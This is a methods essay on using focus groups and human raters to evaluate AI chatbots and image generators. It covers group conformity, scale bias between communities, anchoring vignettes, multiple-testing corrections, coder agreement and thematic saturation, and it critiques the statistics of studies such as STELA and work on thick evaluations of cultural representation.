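Many qualitative researchers would object to treating all this influence as a defect. Oregon State University's *Focus Groups* explains that focus groups are for studying a group's interactions and evaluations, and are a poor way to simply interview more people. People also refine and contest one another's reasons, which can improve their judgement. In the text chats, the groups' agreed estimates had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first estimates. This replicated an earlier result from face-to-face groups. In a second experiment, groups told to break a problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their initial guesses. Judgements about offence or fairness usually lack the correct answers that those questions had, but a discussion can still expose a mistaken fact or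 a bad argument.

Schmude and colleagues compared individual interviews with group discussions and found some benefits and drawbacks to discussion. Participants could consult 36 printed explanations of the algorithm's data, workings, use and purpose, then answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal against his classification. People interviewed alone averaged 3.2 correct answers, while people in groups averaged 2.2. Interviewees often calculated the man's exact score, whereas every group settled for an educated guess.

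Much of that gap may come from who took part. The researchers did not assign people to the two settings at random, and 11 of the 12 interviewees had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. Among university-educated participants, the average was 3.2 for those interviewed alone and 2.9 for those in groups. Interviewees also had 20 minutes for the questions, five more than the groups.

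The advantage of the groups was that participants heard each other's arguments. In one group of charity staff and volunteers, a participant pointed out that the algorithm favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. Another answered, "Those are strong arguments." Three of the four had supported the algorithm at first, and all four opposed it afterwards. Another group debated whether a job-seeker's record consists of objective facts, and one member called such exchanges the centrepiece of the study. Several people interviewed alone said they missed hearing other perspectives.

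But discussion didn't help everyone to contribute. Some members of the two job-seekers' groups struggled with the written explanations and gave up. One said, "I'm too stupid for that", and another felt that everything had already been said. This is a serious drawback for a team that most wants to hear from the people an AI system affects. A few individual interviews alongside the groups could reduce it.

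### First and second ratings

Private ratings made before the discussion are nearly independent if recruiters find people separately and assign them to groups at random, so researchers can analyse these ratings person by person. Ratings made after the discussion need group-level analysis. The simplest method is to average the ratings within each group and compare the averages. Statistical models that keep the individual ratings can also account for clustering within groups, but Hemming and Taljaard warn that these models need a small-sample correction when there are fewer than about 40 or 50 groups.

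An anonymous second rating lets people depart from what they said aloud. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* recommends comparing each person's public and private answers to distinguish going along with a group from being persuaded by it. Schmude and colleagues had participants drop coloured slips into a closed container, so the researchers could match each person's two votes without other participants seeing them. In three groups that had been unanimously against the algorithm and had jointly rejected it, one member then privately voted for it. This is partly why the ICC of the votes fell slightly after discussion, from 0.39 to 0.30.

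Voting anonymously doesn't remove all pressure to agree. In a group of retired volunteers, only one of four supported the algorithm at first, but the group ended up approving it. One member agreed to say yes "not because I've changed my mind" but to reach a common answer. Another said yes while leaning towards no. Both then voted yes on their private slips as well.

A change between the two ratings therefore doesn't show why a person answered differently. They may have heard a good argument, wanted to agree, or begun to read the scale differently. Even if they were persuaded, they may not be closer to the truth. Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to guess the number of sweets in a jar. After discussion, private estimates within a group became strongly correlated, but only 76 of the 147 participants improved on their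 first estimate. The average error still fell, because a few people whose first estimates were far off improved a great deal.

The group average can hide most of the changes in individual votes. In Austria, 11 of the 31 group members changed their vote, but the number in favour rose only from 10 to 11. Two of the 12 people interviewed alone changed theirs. The higher rate of change among group members may be an effect of discussion, but the samples are too small to show that it is, and six of the 11 changes came from two groups.

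People's understanding can also change without their rating of it changing. Schmude and colleagues asked people before and after how well they understood the algorithm. Of the 43 participants, 20 gave the same rating both times, 12 gave a higher one and 11 gave a lower one. Yet people said they had learned a good deal. One explained that her understanding was still "good" but much better informed than before. Seeing how much there was to know had apparently raised the standard they judged themselves by.

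Asking people how much their views have changed cannot replace rating those views before and after. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes research in which people who had read conflicting evidence about the death penalty reported that their views had become more extreme. Later studies that measured attitudes before and after did not find that shift.

Ratings can also change without any discussion. People become familiar with the task, and an unusually high or low first rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because part of it was chance. Researchers can allow for this by having some participants rate twice without a discussion in between, or by leaving some outputs undiscussed. In the text-chat experiment, answers to undiscussed questions improved a little on the second attempt, and answers to discussed questions improved more. The difference between these improvements is a better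 estimate of the effect of discussion than the full improvement on discussed questions. It may be somewhat too low, because people can apply an argument they heard about one question to the others.

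## When a difference between groups' scores can be trusted

In the earlier example, five members of a religious minority gave a chatbot an average of 3 out of 7, while fifteen other people gave it an average of 5. That gap could reflect a real difference in opinion, but it could also be due to chance, or the five may have read the scale more strictly. The groups may also have seen different answers from the chatbot, or the recruiter may have found the five through a campaigning organisation and the fifteen through an online panel. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a confidence interval deals only with chance.

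*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) includes a gap between groups' ratings that has fewer alternative explanations than most. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered "Great!" and promised to wait. Among American raters, 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe. They all read the same conversation, so different material cannot explain the gap. They also chose between safe, unsafe and unsure, so personal scoring habits have less effect than on a seven-point scale. By Fisher's exact test, the probability (p) that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is about 0.02.

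But the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and anyone who searches many conversations for a striking gap will find some that are due to chance. This gap is credible mainly because lynch mobs terrorised Black Americans for generations, so a researcher could have predicted its direction before seeing any ratings.

### When averages mislead

Averaging Likert ratings treats the steps of the scale as equal, and sometimes which group has the higher average depends on that assumption. Suppose two groups rate a picture from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (completely harmful). Everyone in the first group answers 3. In the second group, half the people answer 2 and half answer 5. The second group's average is higher, at 3.5 against 3. But perhaps raters see a big difference between 2 and 3 and only small ones above that, so that the five answers stand for 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. Then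 the first group averages 4 and the second still averages 3.5.

If one group has the larger share of answers at or above every point on the scale, its average stays higher however the points are spaced. These two groups don't meet that condition, because more of the first group answered 3 or above and more of the second answered 4 or above. With a few dozen participants, researchers can print how many people gave each answer, which would also show that the second group was split.

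Larger projects can check whether the steps of a scale work at all. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hate speech. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which separates four influences on every answer:

log(probability of answer k ÷ probability of the answer just below it) = comment − question − rater − step

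Here "comment" stands for how hateful the comment is, and "question" for how much hatefulness it takes before people agree with the question. "Rater" stands for how reluctant the rater is to call anything hateful, and "step" for how hard it is to move up to answer k. On a working scale, every step is harder than the one before it.

In the collection, the five answers to a question about genocide were merged into two because people had not used them as ordered steps. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same questions and found the steps out of order for violence, dehumanisation and genocide. The models still agreed well with one another on violence, so agreement among raters does not prove that a scale works.

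A study with a few dozen people has too little data to estimate all these quantities reliably. Different raters also have to judge some of the same comments. Otherwise, researchers using the model cannot distinguish a harsh rater from one who happened to get hateful comments.

### Equal opinions, unequal scores

People differ in which parts of a rating scale they tend to use. A 1995 article, *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, compared more than 5,000 high school students on 57 seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the end points most often. A habit of choosing end points pushes a group's average away from the middle, which lowers the score of a system the group dislikes and raises the score of one it likes.

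A stricter standard for every number has a simpler effect, which is to lower a group's scores. In the invented example below, two groups of five people hold the same opinions of a chatbot's answer, on a hidden scale from 0 to 100. People in group A give a 2 once their opinion reaches 10, and another point at 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85. People in group B give a 2 only when their opinion reaches 25, and another point at 40, 55, 70, 85 and 95. Everyone also rates a second answer for reference, and they all privately place it at 45.

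| | Hidden opinion | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Second person | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Third person | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth person | 65 | 5 | 4 |
| Fifth person | 80 | 6 | 5 |
| **Average** | **50** | **4.0** | **3.0** |
| Reference answer | 45 | 4 | 3 |

Group B scores the chatbot one point lower, although its members think no worse of it. With enough people in each group, the difference would still be statistically significant.

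Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) proposed in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that whole cultures might hold different standards because people judge themselves partly against those around them. This "reference-group effect" distorts comparisons between places. A man of 5 feet 9 will feel a little tall in a country where men average 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 will feel a little short where they average 6 feet. If both rate how tall they are, the shorter man gives the higher score.

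To test the idea, they asked 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada how independent and how group-minded they were. Everyone answered three times: with no stated comparison, compared with most Japanese, and compared with most North Americans. Specialists on Japan had agreed that Canadians should come out as more independent and Japanese as more group-minded. With no comparison, this pattern accounted for only 3% of the variation. It accounted for 31% when people compared themselves with the other group, and it reversed when they compared themselves with their own.

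Participants might have been repeating stereotypes about the other country, so Heine and colleagues also studied people who live in the same country and presumably judge themselves by the same standard. The questionnaires they used did not mention any comparison. Canadian students of European descent scored as more independent and less group-minded than those of Asian descent, as expected. The same questionnaires did not show this pattern between Canada and Japan, where the difference should have been larger.

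Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, challenged this with data on social status. If people rated their status only against their compatriots, a country's average rating would be unrelated to its wealth. But in two large international surveys, people in richer countries rated themselves higher. This refutes the strongest version of the effect, in which local standards cancel national differences entirely. A partial effect could still exist, and Heine and colleagues had said that comparison with others is only one way people judge themselves. It is unclear how far either result applies to ratings of a chatbot, because both concern people rating themselves.

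One recent AI evaluation suggests that people's ratings of an answer depend on what they compare it with. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, had 57 people rate answers that a small language model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Participants then saw the harmful originals beside the rewritten answers and rated the rewritten ones again. They gave lower scores the second time (p = 0.0001), although a harmful original should make its replacement look good. Candello and colleagues suggest that seeing the original made people more critical. Nobody rated the answers twice without seeing the originals, so repetition may account for part of the drop.

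### Anchoring vignettes and measurement invariance

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed measuring differences in respondents' standards and correcting for them. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and several imaginary people, who are described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so respondents who rate the imaginary people differently are probably using the scale differently.

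King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out in a free election. Respondents also rated the say of people in short vignettes, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win, to Moses, who could not vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

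The simplest form of this correction records only whether a person's own rating falls below, at or above their rating of each vignette. One vignette gives three possible results, and each further vignette adds two. In the invented example, the reference answer can serve as a vignette. In each group, two people rate the chatbot's answer below the reference answer, one rates them equal and two rate it above, so the difference between the groups disappears.

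The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing they are evaluating. It also assumes that, apart from random error, everyone sees a vignette as showing the same level of whatever the scale measures. The second assumption is often doubtful in AI evaluation. If one community finds the reference answer more insulting than others do, the correction will subtract that difference of opinion as if it were a scoring habit. Researchers need reference answers whose quality hardly depends on the reader, such as a polite reply that ignores the question.

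The correction also cannot help when people understand the question itself differently. In a follow-up to *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, annotators without specialist knowledge applied the criteria to pictures and found that unclear wording explained many of their disagreements. Small wording changes could settle some of these, but others depended on personal judgement, such as whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative".

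When a group has scored many outputs, researchers can also check whether its scores rise with the severity of the problems. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) test whether a group gives higher harm scores to the items that trained raters call unsafe. If a group's scores are low but in the right order, the group may just use high scores sparingly. However, trained raters follow a company's guidelines, so a group that disagrees with those guidelines would look insensitive to harm. Mishra and colleagues also offer a version that uses the other crowd raters' judgement as the reference, and they warn that the results depend on the choice of reference.

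Psychologists call the general requirement measurement invariance, which means that the same score means the same thing in every group. They usually test it by asking several questions about the same quality and modelling each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × opinion + noise

The loading is how strongly the answer rises with the opinion, and the intercept is the answer someone gives when their opinion is at zero. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) distinguishes metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings, from strong invariance, which also requires the equal intercepts researchers need to compare averages. Groups A and B have about the same loading, but group B's intercept is roughly a point lower.

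Unequal standards can hide a real difference between groups as well as create a false one. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) compared the views of English speakers and people who answered in another language on the use of AI agents in online dating. The two groups seemed equally open to approaches from other people's agents. But on two of the seven questions, English speakers needed to be more open before they chose anything above the lowest answer. After the researchers adjusted for this, English speakers scored 0.20 higher for openness on the model's scale, a difference that their higher threshold had cancelled out in the original comparison.

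*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) disputes that scores must pass invariance tests before cultures can be compared. It argues that the tests grew out of concern for fairness in high-stakes selection of individuals, and that their assumptions seldom suit comparisons of societies. It recommends checking whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. Both approaches typically need hundreds of respondents, more than most discussion studies have. These studies can still include a few reference outputs and ask participants what a score of 3 means to them.

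### Testing many subgroups

Researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually get a statistically significant difference, even if no real differences exist. In that case, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. A team that breaks down four questions by age, gender, language, education and experience is already running 20 tests.

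The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a small study will then miss most real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared subgroups on a much larger scale in *Whose View of Safety?*. They recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. Each rater saw about 50 randomly assigned images, and people from at least 20 of the combinations judged every image, so the groups saw comparable material. However, all the raters came from one online recruitment platform.

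The differences between broad groups were small. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher one than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. For the youngest raters compared with the oldest, the chance was 50.3%. Even that difference was statistically significant, because the study had about 32,000 ratings, but it is too small to matter in practice. When raters estimated how harmful other people would find an image, the 57% for Black and White raters fell to 53%. The conversation about the lynching tree shows that the gap can be much wider on a single image, which an average over 1,000 images would hide.

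Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether members of each group agreed more with one another than with outsiders. Of the 41 groups and combinations of groups they reported, 12 showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and three remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Those three were Black raters as a whole and Black raters in each of the two younger age groups. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 41 tests, so it probably does not explain all 12. The other nine may include real differences, but another study would have to confirm them.

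The December 2025 evaluation by Candello and colleagues is closer in size to a typical discussion study. Its 57 participants all worked for one multinational company, and 17 of them also joined moderated live sessions. Each person made 12 choices between a harmful answer and its rewritten version, three for each of four criteria. They preferred the rewritten version 66.8% of the time.

For the subgroups, Candello and colleagues report odds, the number of times people chose the rewritten answer divided by the number of times they did not. Compared with native English speakers, the odds were 50% lower for people whose first language was South Asian and 30% lower for speakers of Latin-based languages, but 40% higher for speakers of other languages. They were 20% lower for people outside the United States, 30% lower for people with no experience of annotation and 20% lower for those with more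 than six months' experience of AI. The gap looks smaller in percentages, with native English speakers choosing the rewritten answer 69% of the time and everyone else 64%. The overall analysis found no significant effect of location, language or experience.

The abstract nevertheless states that native language, AI work experience and familiarity with annotation "significantly influenced evaluations". This claim is based on separate analyses of the four criteria. With four background variables, that means at least 16 tests. If 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. The effect of annotation experience on relevance (p = 0.04) would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. AI work experience had no significant effect in any of the four analyses.

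Native and non-native speakers differed on fairness at p = 0.0002, which would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Candello and colleagues write that non-native speakers were 85% less likely to choose the rewritten answer on this criterion. This must refer to odds, because 88% of all the fairness choices went to the rewritten answers. As percentages, native speakers would have chosen the rewritten answer roughly 96% of the time and non-native speakers 78%. The gap is sizeable, but it depends on only about 20 choices of the original answer. Each participant made three fairness choices, so seven or eight people could account for all of them. The p value appears to treat every choice as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

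The published counts also contain errors. Six people with annotation experience could have made only 72 choices, but the paper lists 420 for them. The totals for people with and without AI experience appear to be swapped. I would treat the difference in fairness between language groups as worth following up, and disregard the finding about annotation until somebody has checked the data.

### Different communities, different dialogues

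In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues asked historically marginalised communities in the United States how chatbots should behave. Between December 2022 and March 2023 they held eight online discussions, two per community, with four to six people in each. The 44 participants were 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

The researchers first asked experts on hateful speech for themes relevant to each community. They then generated hundreds of dialogues per theme by having a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot, and picked ambiguous ones that would give people something to discuss. The model was a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla without chat training, so the dialogues are weak evidence about later chatbots.

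Participants rated six to nine dialogues alone, from 1 (not appropriate) to 7 (fully appropriate), and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the dialogues for 90 minutes with a moderator. After discussing each one, they rated it again without seeing one another's scores. Two researchers turned the objections into rules. For instance, when a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. They merged similar rules from different groups, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said. This produced 38 rules.

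Bergman and colleagues compare the communities by how many rules of each kind each community produced. The article's main text reports no analysis of either set of ratings. The table gives the four categories that matter most for comparing the rule counts.

| Kind of rule | African American | Southeast Asian | Latina/o/x | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Humble | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
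| Impartial | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Considerate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| All other kinds | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **30** | **21** | **21** |

Bergman and colleagues write that the African American groups produced more rules about helpfulness and humility than the others. Their counts contradict this for helpfulness. The Southeast Asian groups produced eight helpfulness rules, and the Latina/o/x groups produced as many as the African American groups. When helpfulness rules are measured as a share of each community's total, the African American groups rank third of four. They did produce the most rules about humility, by a margin of one.

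Even the widest gap in helpfulness, 8 of 30 against 2 of 21, gives a p value of about 0.17 in Fisher's exact test. The widest gap in any category is in consideration, where the women produced four rules and the Latina/o/x groups none, with a p value of about 0.11. Eight categories and six pairs of communities give 48 comparisons, and none is significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for multiple testing.

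The test also finds differences significant too easily, because it treats the rules as independent. One talkative participant can prompt several rules, and the count depends on whether the researchers split an objection in two or merge it with another. The table also counts a rule once for each community that raised it, so 38 rules become 99 entries. The full set has only nine rules about helpfulness, of which the Southeast Asian groups raised eight and the women two.

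A bigger problem is that each community discussed different dialogues. The Southeast Asian participants read one in which a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about the cost of a doctorate and whether a scholarship is available. The chatbot says yes, then says no after learning that the user has worked for five years. Almost anyone would find this reply unhelpful. The African American participants discussed why African Americans are underrepresented in technology, and the women discussed the wage gap. The Southeast Asian groups may have talked more about helpfulness because they care more about it, or because they had read a conversation in which someone needed help. No analysis of these data can separate the effect of the community from the effect of the dialogue, a problem statisticians call confounding. For the same reason, the unreported ratings could not show whether one community was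 stricter than another.

The same problem affects rules that only one community raised. The Latina/o/x participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and the themes for their dialogues included suggestions that Latina/o/x people might be undocumented. Other communities might have objected just as strongly if they had discussed the subject. A rule like this is still useful to a developer, because a chatbot that breaks it will offend some people, but the rule does not show that the objection is unique to one community.

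Recruitment could also have affected the differences between groups' scores. All participants had to speak English fluently, which probably excluded more Southeast Asian and Latina/o/x people than African Americans. The communities also overlap, since an African American woman could have joined either of two sets of groups.

The rules that all four communities produced are better supported. Each community wanted chatbots to give accurate information with sources, avoid stereotypes and make no assumptions about the user. Different people raised these points about different dialogues, so the rules do not depend on one conversation. However, the same research team interpreted all eight discussions and may have favoured certain themes.

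Bergman and colleagues also compared the community rules with those that developers had published for three models. Of the 47 community rules, 10 concerned impartiality, compared with none of the 82 rules for Anthropic's Claude. One or two unusual rules could not account for that gap, but the difference in subject matter may. Participants had spent their sessions on ambiguous remarks about ethnicity and gender, which tend to prompt complaints about bias, while the developers had written their rules for a much wider range of conversations.

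Bergman and colleagues say they wanted detailed insights, not "statistical replicability". They expect the exact views to vary if someone repeats the study, but they expect others to be able to confirm the main themes, especially the shared ones. This is a good defence of the rules and the reasons behind them. Choosing dialogues for each community was also a sensible way to find harms that a general set would miss. But neither point justifies comparing communities by counting rules, because that comparison is statistical.

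A small change in design would have helped. Every group could have discussed three or four common dialogues as well as those chosen for its community, or one of the two groups in each community could have discussed another community's dialogues. If African American participants had read the scholarship conversation and said little about helpfulness, a difference between the communities would have been more plausible. But with only two groups per community, confirming that difference would still have required a larger study.

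## What discussion adds and how many groups are enough

STELA's participants explained what was wrong with the chatbot's replies, which a developer could not learn from a score of 2 out of 7. Discussion can give developers reasons to work with, provided they are people's real reasons.

### Thick and thin evaluations

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, studied how people judge AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. The 37 participants came from India (15), Pakistan (11) and Sri Lanka (11). Local research partners looked for people who differed in ways that matter in each country, such as religion. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event they knew, such as Punjabi women outside a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures, and participants commented individually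 on whether each was a good representation of their experience. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined.

The workshops that followed lasted about four hours and took place in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. Participants discussed what they wanted pictures of their culture to show, tried to improve the pictures by rewriting prompts, and compared their experiences.

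The terms "thin" and "thick" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that somebody closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant, which might be a signal to a friend or a parody of someone else's wink. Qadri and colleagues argue that most evaluations of cultural pictures are thin because they check whether objects look right and ignore what the picture conveys about the people in it. The researchers sorted the participants' judgements into five dimensions.

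| Dimension | What participants looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular real thing looks right | The generator could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Whether something expected is absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach |
| Specificity | Whether the picture shows this culture and not a similar one | Clothes in a picture of Pakistan looked Arab |
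| Coherence | Whether the parts belong together | Women wore jewellery at a press club where women go to protest |
| Connotation | What the picture suggests about people | All the Pakistani men had beards |

A single accuracy score would have hidden most of what participants noticed. One Sri Lankan participant gave a New Year picture two out of five. The mother looked European, one boy seemed to be wearing a sari, and another participant noticed Tamil clothes beside Chinese-looking lanterns. A developer who saw only the score could not tell this mixture from a badly drawn tower. Better reference photographs might fix the tower, but they would not help with the New Year picture, because each item could be a perfect copy of something real and the combination would still be wrong.

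The beards are even harder to score. Many Pakistani men have beards, so every picture could be scored as fully accurate, and the fault is visible only in the whole set. One participant made the point by gesturing at a clean-shaven man in the workshop. The same person suggested that one in four pictures of Pakistani women could show someone from "a modern society", which can't be checked by scoring each picture separately.

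Some information emerged only because participants talked to one another. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described egg-breaking contests at the spring festival of Nauroz, and another described music and sports. A third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi, and might have marked a correct picture of it as wrong. Participants also disagreed about what the pictures were for. Some wanted modern scenes to counter stereotypes, while others wanted to keep the stray cats and electricity poles, and an average of their ratings would have represented neither request.

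Qadri and colleagues analysed the written comments and the workshop transcripts together, so the study doesn't measure how much the discussion added. The complaint about the beards may well have come from someone writing comments alone at home. Another team could now put the five dimensions on a rating form for people with the right local knowledge, which would be much cheaper than a four-hour workshop. The failures came from an image generator from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one may draw the Lotus Tower correctly.

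### From transcript to theme

An analyst might code three remarks from the Pakistani workshop: "all men bearded" for the complaint about beards, "women absent" for a complaint that the pictures contained no women, and "out of date" for a comment that a scene looked like the 1970s. The analyst could then group these codes under a theme, such as "the pictures make Pakistan look backward". The theme is a broader claim than any of the three remarks, so the analyst has to check it against the transcript.

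The analyst can check a theme by looking for passages that don't fit it. Another participant defended the traditional clothes because most women in a bazaar do dress that way, which limits how far the theme applies. The analyst should also check who was speaking. Qadri and colleagues attribute the worry about stereotypes to several participants, but all three remarks above, as quoted in the article, came from the same person.

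When several people share the coding, they usually write a codebook. Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, describe one developed from ten discussions about diet, exercise and diabetes among South Asian adults in Atlanta. Each entry had a name, a definition, instructions for use and an example. The code "denial" covered people who refused a diabetes test or rejected the diagnosis. Of the 50 codes, 21 came from the researchers' list of questions and 29 from what participants brought up. The researchers revised definitions 31 times, 26 of them for codes from their own list. Participants evidently talked about the planned topics in ways the researchers had not expected.

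### Should coders agree?

Hennink and colleagues had two people code some of the same material and settle their differences before coding the rest. Many teams also report a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and each applies the code "stereotype" to ten of them. They agree on 90 passages, including five that both marked and 85 that neither marked. Two people who each picked ten passages at random would agree on about 82, because they would both leave most passages unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. By a common convention, a kappa above about 0.6 is "substantial" agreement, and some researchers ask for 0.8.

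The argument for checking agreement between coders is that a finding should not depend on who did the coding. If one coder finds twelve complaints about stereotypes and another finds five in the same transcripts, counts of such complaints are not a reliable way to compare two communities. Low agreement can also expose a vague definition while there is still time to fix it.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject agreement between coders as a test of their method, reflexive thematic analysis, which has no fixed codebook. Analysts rename, split and abandon codes as their understanding develops, and they examine how their own background shapes their reading. Braun and Clarke argue that meaning comes partly from the analyst's interpretation, so there is no reason to expect a second person to arrive at the same codes. In their view, high agreement mostly shows that the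 coders had the same training. Testing for agreement also favors coarse, obvious codes, since those are the easiest to agree on. They instead judge coding by how deeply the analyst has engaged with the data.

Qadri and colleagues used the reflexive method. All four authors took part, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The method suits a dimension like connotation, where analysts have to interpret what a remark about beards implies. It is a weak basis for counting, and it gives sceptical readers less to check, because outsiders can't easily verify how deeply the analysts engaged with the material. A team can use both methods on the same transcripts, applying a tested codebook to the complaints it wants to count and the reflexive method to the rest.

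### The chance of hearing about a problem

Suppose a share p of a population would notice a problem and mention it. A randomly chosen person stays silent about it with probability 1 − p, and n people who speak independently all stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them raises it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share who would raise the problem | 4 people | 12 people | 44 people |
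|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 22% | 59% |
| 10% | 34% | 72% | 99% |
| 30% | 76% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 10% of people would raise a problem, there is a 72% chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen participants will raise it, and a 34% chance with four participants. This calculation assumes the 10%, so its result can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. If one of the twelve participants complains that a chatbot suggested a forbidden meal, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would complain runs from about 0.2% to 38%. That one complaint is still enough to establish that the problem exists, once somebody has checked the chatbot's answer.

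Silence about a problem is weaker evidence than a mention of it. A problem that 22% of people would raise has about a 5% chance of going unmentioned by all twelve participants. People may also notice a problem and not mention it. If 10% of people notice a problem but only half of them speak up, the chance that at least one of twelve participants mentions it drops from 72% to 46%.

Members of the same group also tend to resemble one another, which lowers the chance further. If the twelve sit in three groups of four, the beta-binomial, a standard model of such clustering, gives 66% for an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 57% for 0.3. Discussion can also raise the chance, when one person's remark reminds another of something they would not have mentioned.

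The formula also shows why purposive sampling makes sense. If, say, only 2% of the public but half the members of the religious minority would spot the forbidden meal, there is a 22% chance that at least one of twelve people drawn from the public would catch it, compared with 94% for four members of the minority.

Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, turned this reasoning into a planning tool. By its calculation, a study needs 29 participants to have an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice if 10% of the population holds it. They offer the tool as an aid, not a requirement. Braun and Clarke (2016) reply in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems* that it rests on flawed assumptions about thematic analysis, and they worry that funders and reviewers will treat it as a requirement anyway. The tool seems reasonable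 for concrete faults like the forbidden meal, which a person either mentions or doesn't. It is less suited to a theme like "the pictures make Pakistan look backward", which the analyst assembled from several remarks.

### How soon groups start repeating themselves

Researchers seldom know how common a problem is before they start, so many say they aim for saturation. *What about N?* (Carlsen and Glenton, 2011) reviewed 220 focus-group studies and found that 183 gave no reason for the number of groups, while 28 cited saturation. The comedians study claimed to have reached it after four groups.

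In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) tracked when each theme first appeared in the 40 discussions about health among African American men in North Carolina. Hennink and colleagues did the same for their ten groups in Atlanta.

| Groups analysed | Themes found, North Carolina (40 groups) | Codes found, Atlanta (10 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 88% |
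| 4 | not given | 94% |
| 6 | 90% | 100% |

The order of the groups made little difference in either study. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* draws on the North Carolina results to recommend two or three groups to find about 80% of themes and three to six to find 90%. These numbers apply to each sub-population separately, so a study of four communities would need four times as many groups.

These percentages look better than they should, because each is a share of what the same study eventually found. If the team in Atlanta had stopped after two groups, it would have had 42 codes and could have reported finding 100% of them. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a rule that avoids this. Researchers count the codes from the first few sessions and stop when the next two or three sessions add new codes equal to at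 most 5% of that count. In Atlanta, the first four groups produced 47 codes. The fifth and sixth groups added three, or 6%, so the team would have continued. The sixth and seventh added two, or 4%, so it could have stopped. Guest, Namey and Chen have tested the rule only on individual interviews.

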